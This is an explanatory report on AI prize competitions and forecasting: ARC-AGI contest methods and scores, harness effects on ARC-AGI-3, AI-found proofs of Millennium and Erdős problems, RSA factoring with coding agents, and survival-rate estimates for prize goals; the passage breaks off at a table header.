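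NVARC's main problem was a shortage of training puzzles, since ARC-AGI-2 came with only about 1,000. The team had a large language model read descriptions of existing puzzles and combine them into ideas for new ones. For each idea, the model wrote one program to draw input grids and several more to turn those inputs into outputs. The team kept a puzzle if enough of the programs produced the same outputs, because that meant its rule was probably clear.

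The winners needed hundreds of thousands of such synthetic examples to train a model with only four billion parameters. Nvidia said this model had outperformed far larger and more expensive ones. The compute cap did not cover this preparation. On Kaggle, the program used test-time training and picked its answers much as the 2024 winners had done.

The contest's paper prizes rewarded systems that needed less training data. ARC Prize gave first place to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which has about seven million parameters and solved about 8 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 by repeatedly revising a draft answer. Third place went to Isaac Liao and colleagues for CompressARC, which trains a new network from scratch on each puzzle and solved about 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2.

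Search without a neural network could still solve some of the new puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program that looks for the shortest set of grid operations that accounts for the examples. It solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation puzzles (13.33 per cent), using about 30 seconds of processor time and costing $0.000035 per puzzle. Developers can study the public puzzles, so this score may overstate the program's ability. When Case and Danger combined it with NVARC's system, the two together scored 31.53 per cent on the Kaggle leaderboard, which uses hidden puzzles.

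By then, systems not bound by the contest's limits were far ahead. On 5 December 2025 the organisers verified a score of 54 per cent for a system from the start-up Poetiq, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. That was 30 percentage points above NVARC's score. The Decoder reported that Poetiq's software has a commercial model write code for each puzzle, runs the code, checks the result and has the model fix any errors, then combines several independent runs. ARC Prize (2025) called such methods "refinement loops" and expected them to push AI reasoning further in 2026.

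### 2026: coding agents on four small cards

Refinement loops also won the capped contest in 2026. As in 2025, entrants had four L4 cards for 12 hours and no internet access, limits that *ARCANA* (2026) also lists for its experiments. Jeremy Berman had led the less restricted leaderboard in 2024 by having a commercial model write and test programs. By 2026, open-weight models were good enough at coding to do the same offline, and entrants had learned to compress much larger models to fit on the cards.

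The entry by Frieder is an example. It used the model with 176 billion parameters that Frieder had pruned and compressed, run by Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. For each puzzle, the system worked as follows:

1. It gave the puzzle to several agents, each in a separate workspace.
2. Each agent looked for the rule, wrote a program to carry it out, ran the program on the examples and corrected it when the output was wrong.
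3. A "refiner" then read the agents' solutions and revised the proposed output grids.

With 240 puzzles in 12 hours, the system had an average of three minutes for each, so it had to run many agents at once. An agent often stops to wait for a program to finish. If the software deletes the model's internal record of the conversation during the wait, the model has to process the whole conversation again. Frieder altered the software to keep that record between steps and moved part of it from the graphics cards to the computer's main memory. He also recorded the agents' work and used it to train the model further by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that led to correct answers. He concluded that the score came from many such choices together, with no single decisive component.

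The other scores suggest that the strength of the language model mattered most, although nobody ran a controlled comparison. A 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard, according to Faisal's report on the ARC Prize. This beat NVARC's result from the year before but was far below Frieder's 87.22 per cent on the same leaderboard.

Open-weight models also scored higher when used in agents than when asked directly. In ARC Prize's own tests in July and August, without any cap, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 61.4 per cent and Qwen3.8-27B 42.4 per cent. The best contest entries scored far higher than both on much less hardware.

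### Four teams over the threshold

The final scores on the private set came out on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25 per cent, and Tufa Labs, a Swiss research laboratory, came second. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85 per cent and that all the winning systems are open source and run offline.

The rules published in the spring offered $150,000 to the first eligible solution to reach 85 per cent, but accounts differ on who received it. Faisal wrote that the four teams shared a $150,000 pool, whereas EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reported that the "first ARC-AGI Grand Prize" went to Chen. Sharing would make sense, because the organisers score the private set only after the contest closes, so no team is clearly first. Chen received the most, about $450,000 from the prizes for scores and papers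 combined.

Across the puzzle and game contests, 8,466 teams made 98,208 submissions, and the organisers awarded nearly $1 million. They received 708 papers, up from 90 the year before.

### How long the capped entries took to catch up

| Date | System | Capped? | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2025 | NVARC | yes | 24.0% |
| 5 December 2025 | Poetiq | no | 54% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | no | 84.6% |
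| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | no | 89.2% |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | no | 92.5% |
| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 | no | 95.0% |
| 2 November 2026 | Fields Model | yes | 91.25% |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | no | 95.8% |

The capped scores are from the private set and the others are from the semi-private set. The dates for NVARC and Fields Model are the days submissions closed.

Gemini 3 Deep Think fell less than half a point short of the threshold in February 2026, and Claude Fable 5 was clearly above it on 9 June, so the first uncapped system to pass did so between those dates. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* already called the puzzles "effectively saturated" in March, largely because of the software developers had built around the models.

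The contest entries were ready by 2 November 2026. They were 146 days, or almost five months, behind counting from 9 June, and nearly nine months behind counting from mid-February. The lag could be a little shorter than either figure, because a capped system may have passed the threshold before the contest closed. Chen's score of 91.25 per cent lagged GPT-5.6 by about four months.

The lag of five to nine months on ARC-AGI-2 is at the short end of the 8 to 16 months estimated for the olympiad mathematics contests. Part of the catching up in mathematics came from a faster graphics card, but the cards did not change on ARC-AGI-2, so all of the catching up there came from better open models and better methods of using them.

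The gap also narrowed from 30 points at the end of 2025 to fewer than five a year later. Some of that narrowing was inevitable because the frontier models were close to 100 per cent.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can work out how to play an unfamiliar game. At each step, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a set of permitted actions, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026). The agent is not told which cells form an object, what the actions do or how to win. It has to try actions, see what changes, guess the goal and plan a route to it. Each game has several levels.

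The test also measures how efficiently the agent acts. Zeng and colleagues explain that ARC Prize compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number taken by people seeing the game for the first time. An agent scores 100 per cent if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as this human baseline. When the test came out, the score for a completed level was

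score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

up to a maximum, and zero for a level that the agent did not complete. If people need 20 actions and the agent takes 40, it scores 25 per cent. If it takes 200, it scores 1 per cent.

Squaring makes low scores look worse than they would on a test that only counted completed levels. An agent that completed every level but took three times as many actions as people would score only 11 per cent. Squaring also penalises an agent that tries every action in turn, so brute-force search earns little even when it works.

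People can complete all of the games, according to ARC Prize. The organisers published 25 of them and kept others hidden.

### From half a per cent to nearly 100

The best frontier model scored 0.51 per cent on the hidden games in March 2026. The organisers then studied 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Both models still scored below 1 per cent, as The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported in the spring.

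The rise began in July. The table gives scores on the hidden semi-private games, taken from ARC Prize's list of results, its post on GPT-6 Astra, and Faisal. A harness is the software around a model that stores its notes, runs its tools and feeds it the next step. ARC Prize tests models with its own standard harness and, since September, has also tested them with a "provider adapter" that uses features supplied by the model's maker.

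| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | best at launch | 0.5% | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

With the standard harness alone, the best score rose from 0.5 to 81 per cent in less than eight months. Comparing scores across the columns gives a much faster rise, from 7.8 per cent in July to 99.9 per cent in September, but part of that increase comes from a change of harness.

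ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. In its working notes, the model wrote the game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the board and plan moves.

### What the harness changes

OpenAI first raised the problem in July, in its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8 per cent on the games. OpenAI's researchers found two causes. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), describes them in detail.

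The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and a few short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including early moves that often contained the experiments that had revealed the rules.

OpenAI changed both. Its own harness kept the reasoning between turns and, when the conversation grew long, replaced the older part with a summary, which developers call compaction. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as much text. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model had got past the first.

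Other developers went much further with their own elaborate harnesses. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports a score of 85.1 per cent for Sol on the public games, at less than $20 a game, although its budget differed from that of ARC Prize's test. Zeng and colleagues had the model write each game's mechanics as a program, test the program's predictions against what happened, and plan its moves inside the program. They reported 95.35 per cent with Sol and 98.98 per cent with two Claude models.

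These scores come from games that anyone can play and study. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues also reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which can only raise the total. Their result is therefore good evidence that a harness can make a large difference, but weaker evidence about how well a model would do on hidden games.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September with both of its harnesses on the hidden games. ARC Prize broke the results down by reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before each move. The costs here are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

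| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

The adapter gave better scores for less money at every level. More effort also made the runs cheaper, because a model that reasons more finishes a game in fewer moves. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in games Astra completed with both harnesses, the adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens and ran about 3.66 times as fast.

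### Which score counts

ARC Prize defends its standard harness because it gives every model the same minimal setup. When OpenAI published its July results, the organisers replied that their scores use no provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. If every company could use its own software, the leaderboard would partly rank software teams. A harness can also supply some of the ability the test is supposed to measure. The test is meant to show whether a model can find its own strategy for exploring a game, and telling it to write the game as a program and test its predictions gives it one.

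Constantin makes the strongest case against the 99.9 per cent score. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7 per cent through the adapter, 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the standard harness. She also notes that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent mixes the two harnesses.

OpenAI replies that no benchmark measures a model by itself. The adapter contains no hints about the games. It lets the model keep its earlier reasoning and summarises long conversations, and developers who build ordinary products with the model can use the same features. A person who forgot their reasoning after each move would also play badly, and the result would not be a fair measure of their intelligence. The Decoder also identified a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older OpenAI interface that lacked features already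 available for Claude. If so, the standard harness was more minimal for Sol than for Claude.

The figures also suggest that the model, and not only the harness, produced Astra's score. With the standard harness, changing the model from Sol to Astra raised the score from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, a larger gain than Astra got from the adapter. OpenAI's two settings had raised Sol only to 38.3 per cent, on the public games. A model has to be good enough to use what it remembers. The 96.7 per cent without reasoning is harder to interpret. There was little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so most of the benefit probably came from keeping more of the game's history.

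The adapter score is usually better for forecasting, because the question is when a capability becomes available to someone who sets the model up sensibly. By that standard, an AI system first matched the human baseline on the hidden games on 17 November 2026, less than eight months after the test's release. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models, but its ranking is not neutral. Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with it and trailed by two with the adapters. Above all, forecasters should avoid combining standard and adapter scores in one trend line.

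### The games under the contest's limits

The organisers offered $700,000 for a score of 100 per cent on the games, and smaller prizes for the best agents. Two of these, called milestone prizes, went to the best open-source agents at the end of June and the end of September. ARC Prize awarded $37,500 at the first milestone. Teams could therefore study the leading agents' code in time to use it, as entrants in the Vesuvius Challenge had done.

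Entrants had one RTX PRO 6000 card for nine hours. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56 per cent, ahead of Fields Model, and that nobody claimed the $700,000 prize.

The contest let entrants write their own harnesses, and much of their work went into memory. In Frieder's system, each agent made a few moves at a time to test a guess about the rules. It then saved files listing the rules it had confirmed or ruled out, along with any reusable scripts. When the conversation grew too long for the model, the agent started a new one with those files. Frieder did not train the model on the hidden games, so anything it learned about them was in the files and the conversation. After six hours, one of his chosen submissions switched to a version of the model with extra reinforcement learning. His best score on the public leaderboard was 75.56.

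The first-prize paper took a similar approach. Faisal says that Alexis Fox and co-authors gave the model a complete record of what it had seen and done, which it could search with code. This goes further than compaction, since a summary may omit a detail that matters later.

Contest entries are best compared with the adapter scores, because both used harnesses that preserved the model's progress. GPT-6 Astra was the first frontier model on ARC Prize's list to exceed 72.56 per cent, on 2 September. The best score before it was 30.2 per cent, on 24 July. The capped entries reached 72.56 per cent by 2 November, so they were two to three and a half months behind. If the self-reported results on the public games are a fair guide, frontier models with custom harnesses had already passed that score in July, and the lag was closer to four months.

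Even the longer figure is less than the lag on ARC-AGI-2. But 72.56 per cent is well short of the prize's threshold, and the last 27 points may take longer to gain. In the first quarter of 2027, the organisers plan to release ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether AI can come up with new ideas. If they retire the prize for the games then, its record will be a censored observation of a little over seven months, although an uncapped system reached the same score two weeks after entries closed.

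## Standing rewards for unsolved mathematical problems, and AI's solutions in 2026

The organisers of the AIMO contests already had the answers to their olympiad problems, but other sponsors have offered money for problems that nobody had solved, expecting a person to win it. In 2026 people using AI settled two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, at least two questions for which the mathematician Paul Erdős had offered cash, and a code-breaking challenge that once carried a $75,000 reward.

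| Goal | Task posed | Prize opened | First reached under any rules | First reached under the prize's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | 1904 | May 2000 | 2002–03 | March 2010 |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | May 2000 | November 2026 | late 2028 at the earliest |
| Navier–Stokes problem | 1934 | May 2000 | September 2026 | September 2028 at the earliest |
| Erdős's unit distance problem | 1946 | before 1996 | May 2026 | no written rules |
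| Sunflower conjecture | 1960 | before 1996 | November 2026 | no written rules |
| Factoring RSA-896 | 2001 | 2001 | September 2026 | never; offer ended in 2007 |

### Seven problems and one refusal

On 24 May 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private American foundation, promised $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems, with no time limit. The oldest is the Riemann hypothesis, and the newest is P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

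Of the Millennium Prize Problems, only the Poincaré conjecture was solved before 2026. It states that a closed three-dimensional space in which every loop can shrink to a point must be a three-dimensional sphere. The Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman posted his proof online in three papers between November 2002 and July 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Other mathematicians spent about three years writing out the details. The Clay Mathematics Institute awarded him the prize in March 2010, but he declined it (Wikipedia, *Millennium Prize Problems*). He said that Richard Hamilton, who had invented the method Perelman completed, deserved as much credit as he did.

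### What Clay requires

The Clay Mathematics Institute's directors approved the current rules for its Millennium Prizes in 2018. Under these rules, set out in *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution must appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. At least two years must then pass, during which other mathematicians examine the solution and come to accept it. If the institute thinks the solution merits closer study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field, and decides whether to award the prize after the committee reports.

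The institute can relax its criteria for a suitable publication if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct. It has sole power to interpret or change the rules, and it keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years. The rules do not restrict computing power or require entrants to publish their code. A proof must be accepted by mathematicians to win, so the date a problem counts as solved for the prize depends on how quickly they can read the proof.

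### Which Navier–Stokes problem OpenAI settled

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid of constant density, with velocity *u*, pressure *p*, viscosity ν and outside force *f*, the main equation is

∂*u*/∂t + (*u* · ∇)*u* = νΔ*u* − ∇*p* + *f*

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up friction, pressure and the outside force. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in finite time.

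Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, the official description of the problem, asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

- **A:** with no outside force, every smooth starting motion in infinite space stays smooth for ever.
- **B:** the same holds in a space that repeats itself periodically.
- **C:** in infinite space, some smooth starting motion and some smooth outside force have no smooth solution of bounded energy for all time.
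- **D:** a similar breakdown happens in the periodic space.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof of C and D in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The fluid begins at rest, and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex spirals inward and thins, and its speed increases without limit while its energy stays finite. The force must balance the other terms in the equation. Those terms become enormous, so the proof has to make them cancel precisely enough for the remainder to stay smooth.

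The result does not refute A or B, because both assume no outside force. Whether a fluid always stays smooth without one is still a substantial open question, but Fefferman offered the four versions to give solvers "reasonable leeway", so a proof of C is enough for the prize.

The method draws heavily on work by two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they had built breakdowns by stacking infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow, but the layers' combined force was not smooth. Fefferman called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

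The successful group of OpenAI agents, with about 10,000 running at once, found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to write and check it in Lean, the proof-checking software. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens generated across all the problems attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Both figures exceed the prize, which OpenAI says it does not intend to claim. The company started the project after hearing a rumour that others had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour turned out to be about Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had settled a related problem about frictionless fluids.

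### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all the "non-trivial" zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. If it is true, the number of primes below any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge released a four-page note and the proof's source code in Lean, but no conventional paper.

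People could verify the proof without reading its 17 million lines of code, because Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each step. They needed only to confirm that the theorem at the end was the right one. Its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the code's five main theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms. The communities certified the proof one day after its release.

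### Who would get the money

Clay's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC in early December that the rules predate AI and that the institute had not decided who should receive the $1 million, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*. 부산일보's *AI가 푼 리만 가설, 상금 13억 원 누가 받나* (2026), a Korean newspaper report of the same interview, also describes the institute as struggling with the question.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026 calls the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but expects an arduous journey to reach "the required state of rigorous human understanding". It concedes that the rules date from a time when formal proof checking was far less developed, but defends their principles, which concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

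Lean has verified that the proof is correct. Acceptance in the institute's sense could still take years, because mathematicians must first turn the code into an argument they can follow. The two-year waiting period has probably not started either, because the code was posted on a website rather than published in a refereed journal. Even if a journal had published the proof on the day Alpöge released it, the institute could not pay the prize before 20 November 2028 without changing its rules.

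Who solved the problem is harder to decide. The rules allow the institute to pay "one person" or to divide a prize among "multiple solvers of a Problem or their heirs". Claude cannot win because it is not a person and has no heirs. A company might be able to, since the rules do not define "person" and the section of American tax law they cite to exclude certain people also covers corporations. But the mention of heirs suggests that the drafters had humans in mind.

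The best argument for paying Alpöge is that he chose the problem, directed the work and took responsibility for the result, and mathematicians have long received credit for proofs that relied on computers. The main argument against paying him is that in those proofs the computers did calculations that people had planned, whereas here the model may have supplied the central ideas. Deciding between these views would take a detailed record of who contributed what, and the institute has no rule requiring one. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) raises the same difficulty with OpenAI's paper, which names the company as author but acknowledges mathematicians and models working together.

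The rules require the institute to consider whether a solution depends crucially on insights that others had already published, and allow it to include those people in the award. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could therefore receive part of the Navier–Stokes prize even though OpenAI does not want it. The rules do not provide for sharing the award with people who later explain a proof, although they may do much of the remaining work in the Riemann case.

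### Erdős's cheques

Erdős offered about $25 to $10,000 for solutions to problems he liked, with larger sums for those he thought harder. He used no committee and set no waiting period. After he died in 1996, his friend Ronald Graham kept paying the prizes, but Graham died in 2020, and it is unclear who would now decide whether a company's AI had earned a prize.

Erdős offered $500 for the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model settled it in May 2026 without step-by-step human guidance, according to BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Model Autonomously Cracks 80-Year Math Problem, Shifting AI Research Stakes*. The sunflower conjecture carried a $1,000 reward. Three sets form a sunflower if every two of them have the same elements in common, as {1,2,3}, {1,4,5} and {1,6,7} do. Erdős and Richard Rado conjectured in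 1960 that a collection of sets with *n* elements each must contain a sunflower if it has more than C^*n* members, for some fixed number C. The mathematician Gil Kalai reported that OpenAI settled this too, in papers released on 24 November.

These sums were tiny compared with the cost of an AI laboratory's time, but the computing was not always expensive. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result in a batch released on 6 October used computing equivalent to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

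### How long conjectures last

Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette, then at ETH Zurich, were among several researchers who had tried to estimate how long a conjecture stays open. In 2012 they studied a sample of famous conjectures, including some that were still open. They could not reject the simplest model, in which each open conjecture has the same 1 per cent chance of being resolved each year, which implies an average wait of 100 years. They warned that the data were sparse and that the number of mathematicians had grown enough to hide the true pattern.

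AI Impacts, a research group that gathers evidence for forecasting AI, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. It used the Kaplan–Meier method to account for conjectures that were still open. For example, if 50 conjectures in the sample were still open at age 30 and one was resolved at that age, the estimated share still open is multiplied by 49/50. A conjecture that is only 20 years old counts in the calculations up to age 20 and then drops out. The results fitted a half-life of 117 years, or a chance of about 0.6 per cent a year that an open conjecture is resolved.

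Both samples make the typical wait look longer than it is, because a conjecture proved within a month rarely becomes famous enough to appear on a list of famous conjectures. This bias matters less for the problems below, which were all famous by 2026.

A cruder forecast uses only a problem's age. If a problem has been open for T years, and today is equally likely to be any point in the time it stays open, the chance that it is solved in the next year is 1/(T + 1). The table gives the chance of a solution during 2026 by each method. The years the Clay problems were posed come from ChatSlide's *OpenAI Cracked Navier-Stokes. Next Target* (2026).

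| Problem | Posed | Hisano and Sornette | AI Impacts | Age alone | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% | proved |
| Navier–Stokes | 1934 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% | settled (C and D) |
| Hodge conjecture | 1941 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.2% | open |
| Unit distance problem | 1946 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.2% | settled |
| Yang–Mills mass gap | 1954 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.4% | open |
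| Sunflower conjecture | 1960 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.5% | settled |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | 1965 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.6% | open |
| P versus NP | 1971 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.8% | open |

The two Erdős problems are in the table because AI solved them, so they cannot fairly test the forecasts, but the six Clay problems can because the institute chose them in 2000. Hisano and Sornette's rate gives 0.06 expected solutions among the six in 2026 and about a one in 700 chance of two or more. AI Impacts' rate gives about 0.035 expected solutions and about a one in 1,900 chance of two or more. The forecast from age alone does slightly better, giving a chance of about one in 440.

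Past rates of solution were a good guide until 2026. From May 2000 to the end of 2025, the seven Clay problems were open for about 157 problem-years and one was solved, a rate of 0.64 per cent per problem per year. Between January and early December 2026, the remaining six were open for about 5.3 problem-years and two were solved, a rate of 38 per cent. Two solutions are too few to establish a new rate, but even the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval, about 4.6 per cent, is seven times the earlier rate.

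No one could have predicted this jump by assuming a constant rate, though the solution of the unit distance problem in May was a warning. OpenAI's September project also provides some evidence about the other four Clay problems. The project put agents on all the open Clay problems, then moved them to Navier–Stokes after a related result looked promising, so for the other four it shows only that a few days of effort were not enough.

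### The RSA numbers

Forecasters could measure progress in factoring, unlike progress in proving conjectures. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two primes that were multiplied to make a large number. RSA Laboratories, a research arm of the company that sold the system, published a list of such numbers in 1991 and offered cash for factoring them, partly to learn how long a secure key had to be. In 2001 it added a second list, with prizes from $10,000 to $200,000. It paid prizes for the factoring of a 576-bit number in 2003 and a 640-bit number in 2005, then withdrew the remaining prizes in 2007.

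With the best known method, the number field sieve, the work grows roughly exponentially with the cube root of the number's length. Computing power had been growing exponentially with time. The cube root of the record length should therefore rise in a nearly straight line, and in 2000 the Australian computer scientist Richard Brent fitted one:

year = 1928.6 + 13.24 × D^(1/3)

where D is the number of decimal digits. For the 232-digit RSA-768, the cube root is about 6.14, which gives the end of 2009. Researchers announced its factors in December 2009.

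| Number | Digits | Bits | Brent's line | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-576 | 174 | 576 | 2002 | December 2003 |
| RSA-200 | 200 | 663 | 2006 | May 2005 |
| RSA-768 | 232 | 768 | 2009 | December 2009 |
| RSA-250 | 250 | 829 | 2012 | February 2020 |
| RSA-260 | 260 | 862 | 2013 | 3 September 2026 |
| RSA-896 | 270 | 896 | 2014 | 19 September 2026 |

The line was accurate to within a year and a half until 2009, but the 2020 record came eight years later than it predicted. The next two records came six and a half years after that, 16 days apart. PostQuantum.com reported in September 2026 that Eric Lu of Cognition had factored RSA-260 with the company's coding agent, Devin, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic had factored RSA-896 with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used idle machines.

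Factoring RSA-896 takes roughly six or seven times as much work as RSA-250, according to the standard formula for the sieve. RSA-250 took about 2,700 core-years of processor time, so RSA-896 needs about 18,000, or a little over two months on 100,000 cores. Large companies had owned that much hardware for years. They probably lacked skilled people willing to spend months on the software for a number that no longer carried a prize, and coding agents greatly reduced the labour needed. The 2026 records were therefore late in catching up with the available hardware, and RSA-896 was still factored 12 years later than Brent's line had implied.

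Factoring RSA-1024, for which the company once offered $100,000, takes about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896. Weis said that keys of that length are now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of data-centre graphics processors.

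## What the solve dates show when they are put together

Since 1980, sponsors have offered prize money for fourteen AI goals with a fixed threshold, so anyone can tell whether and when a system reached it. The table below leaves out the Hutter Prize and DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which had no fixed threshold, and the rewards for mathematical problems, which sponsors expected people rather than AI systems to win.

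The numbers in brackets are years since the prize opened. A plus sign marks a censored observation, where the offer ended or is still running without a winner. Where only the year is known, the count runs from the middle of that year.

| Goal | Opened | First reached under any rules | First reached under the prize's rules | Compute cap | Openness rule | Prize status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
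| Fredkin: world chess champion | 1980 | May 1997 (16.9) | May 1997 (16.9) | none | none | solved |
| Ing: professional at Go | mid-1980s | Oct 2015 (30.3) | never (15.0+) | none known | none known | expired 2000 |
| Loebner: silver medal | 1990 | 2025 (35.0) | never (29.0+) | none known | none known | ended 2019 |
| DARPA: desert | 2003 | Oct 2005 (2.3) | Oct 2005 (2.3) | none | none | solved |
| DARPA: town | Apr 2006 | Nov 2007 (1.5) | Nov 2007 (1.5) | none | none | solved |
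| Netflix: 10 per cent | Oct 2006 | June 2009 (2.7) | July 2009 (2.8) | none | publish the method | solved |
| Winograd: 90 per cent | 2014 | end of 2019 (5.5) | never (2.0+) | none known | none known | ended 2016 |
| Vesuvius: four passages | Mar 2023 | Dec 2023 (0.8) | Dec 2023 (0.8) | none | publish the code | solved |
| AIMO: olympiad gold | Nov 2023 | July 2025 (1.6) | not yet (3.0+) | none stated | publicly shared model | open |
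| ARC-AGI-1: 85 per cent | June 2024 | Dec 2024 (0.5) | never (0.4+) | one P100, 12 hours | public-domain code | ended 2024 |
| K Prize: 90 per cent | Dec 2024 | not tested | not by July 2025 (0.6+) | Kaggle hardware | open models only | unsolved when last reported |
| ARC-AGI-2: 85 per cent | Mar 2025 | Apr 2026 (1.1) | Nov 2026 (1.6) | four L4s, 12 hours | public-domain code | solved |
| AIMO: 47 of 50 answers | Nov 2025 | not tested | never (0.4+) | one H100, 5 hours | open systems | closed Apr 2026 |
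| ARC-AGI-3: 100 per cent | Mar 2026 | Nov 2026 (0.6) | not yet (0.6+) | one RTX PRO 6000, 9 hours | public-domain code | unclaimed |

The unrestricted date for ARC-AGI-2 can be narrowed to a single day. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored exactly 85.0 per cent on 23 April 2026, according to *ARC-AGI-2*, a list of model results from There's AI For That.

Systems have now reached all 12 goals for which an uncapped result exists, but entrants have reached only six of the 14 goals under the prizes' own rules.

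### Estimating a rate

Under the prizes' rules, the 14 goals were open for 76.9 years between them, so the hazard rate, solutions divided by years open, is

rate = 6 / 76.9 = 0.078 per year

If the rate is constant, the share of goals still unsolved after *t* years is e^(−0.078*t*), so half are solved after ln 2 / 0.078 = 8.9 years.

Six solutions are few, and luck alone could have made them four or nine. If goals fall at random at a constant rate, the chi-squared distribution gives the range of rates compatible with *r* solutions in *T* years. Its percentiles are in standard tables. The 95 per cent interval runs

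from χ²(0.025; 2*r*) / 2*T* to χ²(0.975; 2*r* + 2) / 2*T*

The second number in each bracket is the degrees of freedom, which sets the shape of the distribution. For *r* = 6, the two percentiles are 4.40 and 26.12. Dividing each by 2 × 76.9 gives 0.029 and 0.17, so the median wait could be anywhere from about 4 to 24 years.

The same steps give the other estimates in the table below. The figures for "any rules" leave out the K Prize and the 47-answer goal, because nobody has published a test of uncapped systems on their problems.

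| Goals | Solved | Years open | Rate per year | 95 per cent interval | Implied median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
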